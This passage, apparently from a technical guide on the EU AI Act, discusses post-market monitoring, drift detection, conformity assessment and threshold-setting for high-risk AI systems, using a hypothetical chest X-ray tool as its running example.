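The provider has to analyse performance, but the hospital holds the images and diagnoses. Deployers "may" supply data under Article 72, but the Article doesn't oblige a hospital to send a diagnosed sample every quarter. The provider should settle in the sales contract which data the hospital will send. Monthly counts by scanner and age group are easy to share, whereas images and diagnoses are health data and need a legal basis.

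The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the wording of Articles 12, 20 and 26 but changed Article 72. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, instead of adopting a binding template. That is only three months before the rules apply to hiring systems and eleven months before they apply to the X-ray tool. The annexes of AESIA's *Post-market monitoring guideline* list indicators that providers can use, including some for users' actions. For the X-ray tool, one such indicator could be the share of flags that radiologists dismiss.

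The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. These include logging and corrective action, but not the duties in Articles 26 and 72. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details, so the X-ray provider can't yet be sure which rules will govern its corrections.

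In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC made post-market monitoring part of the provider's compliance strategy and gave separate clauses to monitoring, changes, serious incidents and nonconformities. The draft defined corrective action as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity and preventing its return. This goes further than Article 20, under which a provider may simply disable the system. If the X-ray tool starts missing too many collapsed lungs on one scanner, blocking that scanner protects patients at once, but under the draft's definition the provider would still have to find out why.

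### When a correction needs a new assessment

Drift in the images, however large, doesn't by itself oblige the provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. That obligation arises from a *substantial modification*, which is a change to the system rather than to the data. The provider might therefore have to repeat the assessment if it changes the system in response to the drift.

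The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. The Omnibus changed neither provision, and the draft of EN 18286 had almost the same definition.

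It is unclear when a change "affects" compliance. Retraining the X-ray tool changes every performance figure in its documentation, even if they all improve. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, which suggests a fairly broad reading.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after the sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception may not cover a provider that retrains its tool by hand once a year, because the preamble describes continuing to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The provider can still argue that it "planned" the change within the meaning of the general definition of substantial modification.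 It would be prudent to describe any planned retraining in the documentation from the start, so that the assessor can examine it then.

The plan must be specific enough to assess in advance, so a plan to "improve the model as needed" would not qualify. For the X-ray tool, the plan might allow retraining twice a year on new images from scanners A, B and C, with the same network design. The provider would release a new version only if, in a fresh test set, that version detected at least 88% of collapsed lungs on each scanner and its specificity had fallen by no more than two percentage points.

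A hospital that substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it on its own images, becomes the provider under Article 25. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing.

The Act's transitional rules could discourage providers from correcting drift. High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private clinic uses an X-ray tool first sold in early 2028, its data could drift for years without the Act applying to the tool, but a major redesign to fix the problem would bring the tool under the Act. Medical device law would still apply in the meantime.

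### Repeating the original test

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 treats monitoring largely as a repetition of the original test. The organisation must regularly collect data that represent current use and check the network against the same thresholds as before the sale. Keeping the thresholds fixed prevents a provider whose tool has slipped to 87% from lowering the threshold to 86%.

Under the draft, the frequency of checks depends on the risk assessment, and high-risk uses should be checked more often. Suppose a hospital X-rays 10,000 patients a year and 1,000 of them have a collapsed lung. Each percentage point of sensitivity lost means ten more missed warnings a year. Quarterly checks would limit how many warnings are missed before a loss is detected, but each check would include only about 250 collapsed lungs, so the sensitivity estimate would have a margin of error of more than three points either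 way. The provider could check quarterly for large losses and combine four quarters of data to look for small ones.

If a network keeps learning, the organisation must test each updated version on both the new data and the earlier data, and keep the results. A tool that learns to read images from a new scanner could get worse at reading images from the old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) recommends measuring this with *backward transfer*, the change in the result on an earlier task after the system has learned a new one. If sensitivity on scanner A fell from 94% to 91% after training on images from a new scanner, backward transfer would be −3 points.

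The draft calls for full re-evaluations at longer intervals, each repeating the original validation and documenting how the network and its domain have changed. A record of the domain would show, for instance, when hospitals stopped using one of the three scanners.

AESIA distinguishes three kinds of degradation: drift in the inputs, P(*x*); drift in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(*y* | *x*); and systematic error in a model too simple for its task. The third isn't drift, because such a model is inaccurate from the first day, and more data of the same kind may not help.

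The agency also recommends sorting reported errors by whether the deployer misused the system, the system was too inflexible for the deployer's needs, or the system relied on wrong assumptions about the deployer. The provider should record the cause of each problem, whether its fix was temporary or permanent, and how well the fix worked.

In AESIA's example of a system that detects false police reports, the provider expects drift and lets officers correct the system's mistakes. The corrections, without personal details, go into the training data for later versions. This is useful, but it captures only mistakes that somebody notices. If the system labels a true complaint as false and the police drop the case, perhaps nobody will correct the label. To find such errors, the provider would also need officers to investigate a random sample of reports, whatever the system had predicted.

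### A change in the scanner mix

The *population stability index* is a common measure of how much a mix has changed. Banks use it to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those on whom they built a credit score. If *p*_i is the expected share of category *i* and *q*_i is its current share,

index = Σ (*q*_i − *p*_i) × ln(*q*_i / *p*_i)

Suppose the X-ray tool's scanner mix moves from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40:

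| Scanner | Expected share | Current share | Contribution to index | Sensitivity in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0.10 | 94% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 92.5% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 0.14 | 86.25% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | 92% |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a major change, so 0.24 is just short of major. The effect on patients is a separate calculation. If sensitivity on each scanner is the same as before, and collapsed lungs are equally common on all three,

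expected sensitivity = 0.3 × 94% + 0.3 × 92.5% + 0.4 × 86.25% = 90.45%

Expected sensitivity is 1.55 points below the original 92% but still above the floor of 88%. The index can't show whether a shift raises or lowers sensitivity. If hospitals had instead moved from scanner C to scanner A, giving a mix of 65/30/5, the index would still be about 0.25, but expected sensitivity would rise to 93.2%.

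The result for scanner C is based on only 80 collapsed lungs, and its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 77%. That would have reduced overall sensitivity to about 90% in the old mix, but would reduce it to 86.75% in the new mix, which is below the floor. Because the drift has doubled the weight of the weakest evidence, the provider should collect more cases from scanner C first, even though the expected figure is acceptable.

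The index also depends on the amount of data and how the provider groups it. If a hospital divides its patients into ten equally common age groups and looks at 50 images, chance alone produces an index of around 0.2. An empty group makes the index infinite, unless the software adds a small number to each share.

### Testing whether the change is real

A *two-sample test* estimates how likely two sets of data from the same distribution would be to differ at least as much as the observed sets do. For categories such as scanner models, a chi-squared test compares the counts. For a single number such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Whole images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so engineers usually test a short summary, such as the network's outputs. All these tests assume independent cases, so ten X-rays of one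 patient shouldn't count as ten independent cases.

The p-value is a poor measure of harm. With 10,000 images from each of two years, a shift in the mix from 50/30/20 percent to 48/30/22 gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but expected sensitivity falls by less than 0.2 points. A clinic with only 20 new images could have a much larger shift, from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40, and get a p-value of about 0.06, which many analysts would dismiss.

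Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. If a provider tests fresh data every day at the 5% level, it has about an even chance of a false alarm within two weeks. A *sequential test* is designed for continuous checking. For the X-ray tool, the provider could keep a score that starts at 1. Each confirmed collapsed lung that the tool missed doubles the score, and each one it flagged multiplies the score by 0.76/0.88, or about 0.86. If the tool's true miss rate is 12% or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the provider keeps counting. Eight misses among the first 25 cases would bring the score to about 21 and raise the alarm.

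This score works best if the miss rate has doubled to 24%. The alarm then comes after roughly 60 collapsed lungs. At a hospital with only scanner C, where the miss rate is about 14%, the alarm would probably never come, even though sensitivity there is below the floor. A more cautious multiplier would eventually detect such a small loss of sensitivity, but it would need far more cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, recommend sequential tests on a model's errors, so that harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger alarms. Their methods can also use correct answers that arrive late. This seems the best basis for an alarm where the hospital can supply enough diagnoses. But reliably detecting the fall from 92% to 90.45% would take about 2,000 confirmed collapsed lungs, while 100 images are enough to show that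 the scanner mix has changed. The provider therefore needs to test both the model's errors and its inputs.

### A change in how common the condition is

Now suppose the scanner mix stays the same but the tool's customers start X-raying many healthier patients, so that 4% of images show a collapsed lung instead of 10%. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, 10,000 images give these results:

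| | 10% prevalence | 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 920 | 368 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 80 | 32 |
| False alarms | 900 | 960 |
| Alarms that are correct | 51% | 28% |
| Images flagged | 18.2% | 13.3% |

The tool would still pass any test based on sensitivity and specificity, but a provider that had promised a minimum share of correct alarms could fall below it. The provider should probably state sensitivity and specificity as well as the share of correct alarms at several prevalences.

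The provider can estimate the new prevalence from the share of images flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − 10%) / (92% − 10%)

Here 10% is the false-alarm rate and 92% is the sensitivity. If neither has changed, the formula gives a prevalence of 4% when 13.3% of images are flagged. But if prevalence were still 10% and the false-alarm rate the same, a sensitivity of 43% would produce the same share of flags. Without diagnoses, the provider can't tell whether collapsed lungs have become less common or the tool now misses more than half of them.

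### Estimating performance without diagnoses

When the correct answers are unavailable, AESIA suggests *confidence-based performance estimation*, which estimates performance from the model's own probabilities. For example, if the X-ray tool flags 182 of 1,000 images, with an average probability of 50.5% for a collapsed lung, the provider would expect about 92 collapsed lungs among them. If the other 818 images have an average probability of about 1%, the provider would expect about 8 more. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 92 out of 100, or 92%.

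For models that predict a number, AESIA suggests *direct loss estimation*, in which a second model learns to predict the size of the first model's errors.

Confidence-based estimation assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated* and stay so as the data drift. Calibrated means that about 70% of the images with a score of 70% show a collapsed lung. When prevalence falls from 10% to 4%, a score of 50% should fall to about 27%. A tool that doesn't adjust its scores will overestimate both the number of collapsed lungs and the share of correct alarms. If the hospital starts to count only collapsed lungs that need treatment, the scores will be wrong in a way that no one can detect from the images alone.

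In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) developed a related method that uses data with known answers to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across several kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work in general without assumptions about the shift. AESIA repeats a claim by NannyML, which makes monitoring software, that its algorithm can fully capture the effect of data drift on accuracy, but this can be true only where such assumptions hold.

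Estimates of this kind are therefore best for deciding where to look first. The hospital needs diagnoses to settle the question, and these can also be incomplete. If doctors check only the flagged cases, the hospital can calculate the share of correct alarms but not the sensitivity, because it never finds the collapsed lungs that the tool missed. The provider can ask for a second reading of a random sample of unflagged images. The sample has to be large, because only about one in 100 unflagged images shows a missed collapsed lung at 10% prevalence, and about one in 270 at 4%.

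Some of the correct answers needed to check a system's accuracy arrive late or never. A radiologist may read an X-ray within hours, but an employer learns how good a new accountant is only after months, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The cases with early answers may also be unrepresentative. If severe collapsed lungs, which are easier to detect, are confirmed the same day and mild ones a month later, the most recent results will make a detection tool look better than it is.

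### How well alarms match real losses

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared methods for detecting shift on image data sets. Two-sample tests on the outputs of a trained classifier did best overall. The tests also found a shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 6s in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was highly statistically significant, but a further check for harmful shifts classified it as harmless.

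Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. COVID-19 clearly changed the images, and drift tests could detect the change, but the model's overall performance stayed about the same. Whether a test detected drift depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they showed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance alone is a poor way to find out whether data have drifted. Drift alone is also a poor way to find out whether performance has fallen, since a hospital that had switched off the model at the first drift alarm would have lost a tool that still worked.

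Some performance figures can also stay steady while a model's predicted probabilities become less accurate. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this, and one that treated every patient above a fixed predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

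These studies cover few systems, so they don't show how often drift alarms are right in practice. But they are good evidence that a system shouldn't be switched off automatically when the index reaches 0.25, and that an index near zero doesn't show that P(*y* | *x*) is unchanged. An alarm about inputs is better used to trigger a quick investigation.

### From alarm to decision

When an alarm comes, the provider could proceed in this order:

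1. Rule out a fault in the records, such as a software update that saves the wrong scanner name.
2. Check whether the new inputs are inside the written limits, and whether hospitals still use the tool for its intended purpose.
3. Estimate the effect from earlier results for each scanner and patient group, then get diagnoses for a random sample of recent images.
4. Compare the result with the original thresholds, for each hospital as well as overall.
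5. Choose a correction, check whether it is a substantial modification, and record the reasons.

If patients could come to serious harm in the meantime, the provider should restrict the tool without waiting for all the diagnoses. If the restriction turns out to be unnecessary, the provider can lift it quickly.

In the scanner example, the data have drifted but every image is still within the domain's limits and the expected sensitivity is above the floor, so the provider can keep the tool in service while it collects cases from scanner C. It should tell hospitals to expect a sensitivity of about 90% instead of 92%. It must also check each hospital separately, because sensitivity is below the floor at any hospital that now has only scanner C, and that hospital needs a warning or perhaps a block on the tool.

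The provider should be able to show the current mix at each hospital, the results for each scanner with their uncertainty, and a recent diagnosed sample that it compared with the original thresholds. For the fall in prevalence, it has to show that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and that it has told hospitals how many of the alarms to expect to be false. It could reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag, but the tool would then miss more collapsed lungs. Such a change needs a new test, and possibly a new assessment if the provider hadn't planned for it.

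Data in use can drift out of the operational design domain. Suppose a hospital buys scanner D, which soon supplies 15% of its images. The tool withholds a result for each of these images under its rule on scanner models. It still conforms to its claim, but it helps the hospital less each month. The provider should be able to show from the logs that the tool withheld these results and displayed the reason, that the hospital knows what share of its patients gets no early warning, and that nobody has applied the 92% figure to scanner D.

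Software can't check some limits, such as no previous lung surgery, so the provider also needs the hospital to go through a sample of notes and count the patients those limits exclude.

To admit scanner D, the provider has to test the tool on enough images from that scanner against the original thresholds. The code may not need to change, but adding a scanner could still modify the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use, and so count as a substantial modification. A provider that expects its customers to buy new scanners should describe in its first documentation how it will test and admit them. AESIA suggests releasing a retrained version to a small group of users first and watching for problems before releasing it to everyone.

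Sometimes the domain's written conditions no longer match how the tool is used. For example, emergency doctors might start sending patients home when the tool raises no flag, without waiting for a radiologist. The images could all still be within the limits and sensitivity could still be 92%, but missing a collapsed lung would have much worse consequences. The four-point limit on lost sensitivity also depended on a radiologist reading every image, whether or not the tool flagged it.

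The relationship between the inputs and the correct answer can also change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using the Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Each patient's temperature could still be within the usual range for the model's data, so no limit on temperature would have caught the problem.

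In cases like these, the provider can't rely on its old thresholds until it has reconsidered the risks behind them. It should be able to show how it learned about the new use, what could go wrong, and which claims it has withdrawn. If only the definition of a collapsed lung has changed, radiologists can relabel the old test images and the provider can recalculate the results. If the use has changed, the provider must either persuade hospitals to return to the intended purpose or write a new one, with a new domain, new thresholds, new test data and most likely a new conformity assessment. If it retires the tool instead, ISO/IEC recommends a final robustness assessment, which can help whoever designs the replacement.

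## Presenting the evidence and judging it

By this stage, the provider of the X-ray tool has a written domain, several kinds of test results, a monitor for unsuitable inputs and a plan for drift. Someone still has to decide whether all this is enough to justify selling the tool, and for many high-risk systems that person works for the provider.

### Who judges

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the type of system determines who assesses it. For most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and public benefits, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called *internal control*. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona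 Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note that national market surveillance authorities monitor compliance after the system goes on sale. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, however, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. As long as there is no cited standard or common specification for robustness, these providers will need a notified body.

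Providers of regulated products follow the procedure in the safety law for that product. The X-ray tool goes to a notified body for medical devices, which checks it against the AI Act's requirements at the same time. That body can ask for further evidence or tests, and can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

These arrangements are also late. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, lists the missing standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment among the reasons for its changes. Existing notified bodies may cover the AI requirements for a transitional period before they complete their designation under the Act. A body that has assessed scanners for twenty years may have little experience of distribution shift, so the provider can't assume it will spot a gap in the evidence.

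### The technical file and the instructions for use

The provider has to put its evidence into two documents. The technical file is for authorities and notified bodies, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The instructions for use go to the hospital, which normally never sees the file. The Act requires them to cover the following points, among others:

| | Technical file (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
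|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Intended purpose, connected hardware and software, specifications for input data | Intended purpose and, where appropriate, specifications for input data |
| Tests | Procedures, main characteristics of the test data, metrics and why they suit the system, dated and signed reports | Levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and the deployer can expect |
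| Limits | Overall expected accuracy, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Circumstances that may affect those levels and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups |

Neither list mentions statistical uncertainty, so a provider could report a sensitivity of 84% at a new hospital without adding that the tool flagged 42 of 50 cases. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but doesn't require the same for its thresholds. The provider can explain those in the file's section on risk management.

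In its guide, AESIA asks providers to document the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric and how to obtain and interpret it. If the provider can't guarantee a minimum, the system needs a way to alert a human operator or shut down. The documentation should also give the range of any setting that users can change. For example, if the X-ray tool flags images with a score above 0.5 and a hospital raises that to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the tool will flag fewer collapsed lungs, and the 92% figure no longer applies.

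The guide's procedure for assessing robustness has six steps: set objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run and record them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If the system isn't robust enough, the provider goes back to an earlier step, where it may change the objectives, metrics, experiments or analysis, and repeats the process until it reaches its goal.

This is sensible during development, but it doesn't reliably show that the system works. If a tool has about a one-in-five chance of passing the noise test by luck, a provider that repeats the test with new images has about an even chance of passing within three attempts, without improving the tool. In AESIA's employee-promotion example, the provider keeps all its experiments in a version control system, linked to the model version, which would let an assessor count the attempts.

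AESIA's advice on certification is weaker. The agency suggests that providers consider the Hippocratic License and the Responsible AI Licenses to establish guarantees of robustness. These licences restrict what people may do with software, which may well prevent some harmful uses, but they are not evidence that a tool can read a noisy X-ray. AESIA also offers providers who assess themselves a general questionnaire covering the key points of the Act's obligations.

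### A complete claim for the X-ray tool

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated criteria. For version 1.0 of the X-ray tool, used on frontal images of adults, the claim and its evidence fit in one table. The last row adds a new test, in which the provider sent the tool 300 images of children, side views and images from other scanners.

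| Condition | Test | Threshold | Result | Uncertainty (95%) | Action if breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners A, B and C in a 50/30/20 mix | 400 collapsed lungs | Sensitivity at least 88% | 92% | 89% to 94% | Suspend the tool and investigate |
| Scanner C alone | 80 collapsed lungs | Sensitivity at least 88% | 86.25% | 77% to 92% | Block scanner C |
| Noise from low exposure | The same 400, with noise added | Drop of at most 4 points | 3 points | Up to 5.2 points | Tighten the limit on noise |
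| A new hospital | 50 collapsed lungs | Sensitivity at least 88% | 84% | 71% to 92% | Require a local test before use |
| Images outside the limits | 300 images | No image assessed | None assessed | Up to 1% assessed | Correct the rule and tell hospitals |

Only the results for the normal mix of scanners and for images outside the limits clearly support the claim; the other three are uncertain. For scanner C and the new hospital, where the measured sensitivity is below the floor, the provider should take the listed action despite the uncertainty, because it is the one claiming that the tool works.

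Blocking scanner C would also change other rows, because some of their test images come from that scanner. The provider would have to recalculate both the sensitivity in normal use and the effect of noise.

The table is still incomplete, because the claim needs a minimum specificity too.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor, whether from a notified body or from another department of the provider, could start with these questions:

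1. Which version does the claim cover, and does it cover the whole system or only the model? Hospital software may compress the images before the tool receives them.
2. When did the provider set each threshold, and why? The document should be older than the test results.
3. How many tests did the provider run, and does the file include the ones that failed?
4. Where did the test images come from, who made the diagnoses, and how did the provider keep patients from the training data out of the test?
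5. What are the results for each scanner, age group and hospital, and how many cases does each result rest on?
6. What did the provider exclude from the domain, and what share of a hospital's patients does that affect?
7. Which parts of the system come from other companies, and how would the provider find out that one of them had changed?
8. What was the assessor unable to examine, and how does that limit the conclusion?
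9. Which changes require a new test, and who has the authority to stop the tool?

The answers depend partly on the assessor's access. With *black-box* access, the assessor can only send in images and see the results, which is enough to repeat the noise test with its own images. *White-box* access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. Owotogbe and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box* access for access to documents, data, code and the provider's own test results. The assessor needs this to find failed tests, or patients who appear in both the training and test data.

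Their paper is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what a robustness audit should cover. They searched academic databases for studies on assessing AI robustness and kept 74 of 2,890 records. They used these to derive 43 requirements in 16 categories, such as defining the scope of a claim, checking data quality and reassessing after changes. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

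Of the 5,504 ratings, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Support ranged from 72%, for giving stakeholders a larger role when failures would affect them more, to 88%, for audit tools compatible with the system's infrastructure. Owotogbe and colleagues classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported, meaning that the median rating was at least "agree" and at least 75% of ratings were in agreement. They added a 44th requirement, on components from other companies, after two respondents pointed out that it was missing.

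The survey is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. About 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only 17% were in Europe. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. It is also hard to disagree that an audit should check the quality of its data. Support was high for every item, so the ratings don't help an assessor with two weeks decide what to leave out. No one has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more problems, or whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion. The list is best used as a reminder of things an audit could miss.

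The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several respondents wanted the effort to depend on the risk, and one warned against human oversight that amounts to "rubber-stamping". Others objected that having a safeguard doesn't show that it works. For example, the X-ray tool's rule on patients' age gives little protection if a hospital's files often lack a date of birth.

### Value judgements behind the numbers

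An assessor with full access and good answers to every question would still have to judge whether 88% is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that nobody can settle this by technical means alone. They identify four choices that involve values in any performance evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold.

Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The same problem appears in a milder form with the X-ray tool. Suppose the provider has also trained a more sensitive version, and compares the two on 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show a collapsed lung:

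| | Current version | More sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,800 |
| All answers that are correct | 90.2% | 81.5% |

The other version finds 30 more collapsed lungs than the current one but raises 900 more false alarms, or 30 for each extra collapsed lung found. Anyone who thinks that missing a collapsed lung is worse than 30 false alarms should prefer it. The current version has clearly higher overall accuracy, but accuracy gives both errors equal weight, and few doctors would consider them equally bad.

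Combining metrics into a single score can hide this judgement. The *F-score* combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and a number called β sets how much weight sensitivity gets. In this example, the current version has the higher F-score until β reaches about 5.2. An assessor who found "β = 4" in the file would be unlikely to recognise it as a decision about patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the metrics separately and documenting the reasons in words. The provider still has to use judgement to set a threshold for each metric, but that judgement is easier to find.

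Measurement also involves value judgments. A test set can have the right proportions of men and women, and of light and dark skin, yet include almost no dark-skinned women. If the provider barely tests a combination like this, nobody will know how well the system works for it.

The right performance threshold depends on the system's role. If a melanoma detector replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to perform better than dermatologists. If it only adds to visits to a family doctor, a lower threshold may be enough. They expect the harmonised standards to prescribe procedures and leave the choice of threshold to providers, partly because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and partly because there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates.

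CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, fits this prediction. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Providers must take account of the state of the art, which here means generally accepted good practice, not the latest research.

A criterion for acceptable risk can be turned into a threshold. The X-ray tool moves flagged images to the front of the queue, so a patient whose collapsed lung it misses may wait longer than if the hospital had no tool at all. If the provider knows how often such a delay causes serious harm, then

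lowest acceptable sensitivity = 1 − acceptable rate of harm / rate of harm among missed cases

Suppose the provider accepts serious harm to one in 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. By day, when a radiologist reads every image within two hours, perhaps one in 200 missed patients comes to serious harm. The lowest acceptable sensitivity is then 1 − 0.001/0.005, or 80%. At night, when unflagged images wait until morning, the figure might be one in 50, and the tool would need a sensitivity of 95%. The same tool, with a sensitivity of 92%, would therefore meet the provider's criterion by day but not at night.

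The provider's floor of 88% matches neither setting, so an assessor should ask where it came from. The formula opens the figure of one in 1,000 to criticism but doesn't justify it. It also shows that the provider needs evidence about delays and their consequences, which software tests can't supply. The calculation is much harder for a CV ranker, because people disagree about how to count the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant. The draft has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but a provider will probably find those criteria harder to express as a rate.

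### How specific a standard can be

Since so much depends on the use, one could argue that the standard itself should be more specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It starts from the common idea that a system is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Testing this requires deciding which changes count, which outputs matter and how much they may vary, and each decision depends on the context.

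The paper traces the differences to three sources. The *use case* determines which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should reject some harmless ones to be safe, while a shop may accept false alerts to catch more shoplifters. The *data* determine what can go wrong, such as blur in photographs or typing errors in text. The design of the *model* affects its weaknesses. For instance, batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

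The paper illustrates this with two studies of similar neural networks that detect disease in images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States.

The comparison is weaker support than it seems, because it shows that two groups of researchers chose different tests, not that the two products would need different ones. A provider selling the kidney classifier to a new hospital would also face distribution shift, and someone could attack the tuberculosis classifier. Article 15 covers both dangers for both systems. A general standard could require both kinds of test, and both studies used the same metric, the AUROC.

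The legal argument is stronger. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but expected the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. *Lost in Vagueness* questions whether one text can be both that general and that prescriptive. The Commission's formal request went further by asking for specifications for particular domains and uses where relevant.

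The paper proposes a general standard that would define terms, principles and minimum evidence. Below it, each sector would have its own standard, listing the perturbations that matter there, their causes, the stage of development at which they arise, and ways to reduce them. The European standards organisations would run a public repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and describe what had worked for them, to keep the advice current between revisions. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities let providers test systems under supervision.

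There is also a good case for keeping the standard general. Article 15 applies to exam software, border control and medical devices, and the committee has already missed two deadlines with one set of general texts. A dozen sector standards would take much longer, and a company that sells the same speech recogniser to hospitals and courts might have to follow several of them. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. If a standard had made ImageNet-C compulsory in 2019, a pass would now be weak evidence of robustness, because providers would have had years to train on its fifteen corruptions.

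The repository is meant to keep guidance from going out of date, but under the paper's proposal, contributions to it would be informative only. The Commission reviews and cites a fixed text, so following newly added advice would give a provider no presumption of conformity. Companies may also be reluctant to tell their competitors which tests their products failed.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set common requirements for supporting a claim, such as how to define it, what minimum evidence it needs, what access to disclose, and when to reassess it. Tests and thresholds would stay flexible, but the provider would have to justify the ones chosen.

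This seems the right division for the main standard, though it leaves a gap that sector lists could fill. A general text can require the X-ray provider to report results for each scanner with their uncertainty. A list written by radiologists could add conditions too specific for a general text, such as patients lying down for the X-ray, who may be harder to assess. Such a list would also date more slowly than today's benchmarks, because patients will continue to be X-rayed lying down. It therefore makes sense to standardise the conditions for each sector in some detail, leave the test methods easier to change, and have providers justify their thresholds by the risk.

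For regulated products, the Digital Omnibus may help with this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a new paragraph in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask for unified standards covering both the AI Act and the existing product law. Experts on medical devices or machinery could add their conditions to those standards. Hiring has no such product law, and providers usually assess their own systems, so a CV ranker could reach the market without a sector standard or an outside assessor. A list of conditions would probably help most in hiring, although it would be much harder to write than one for X-rays.
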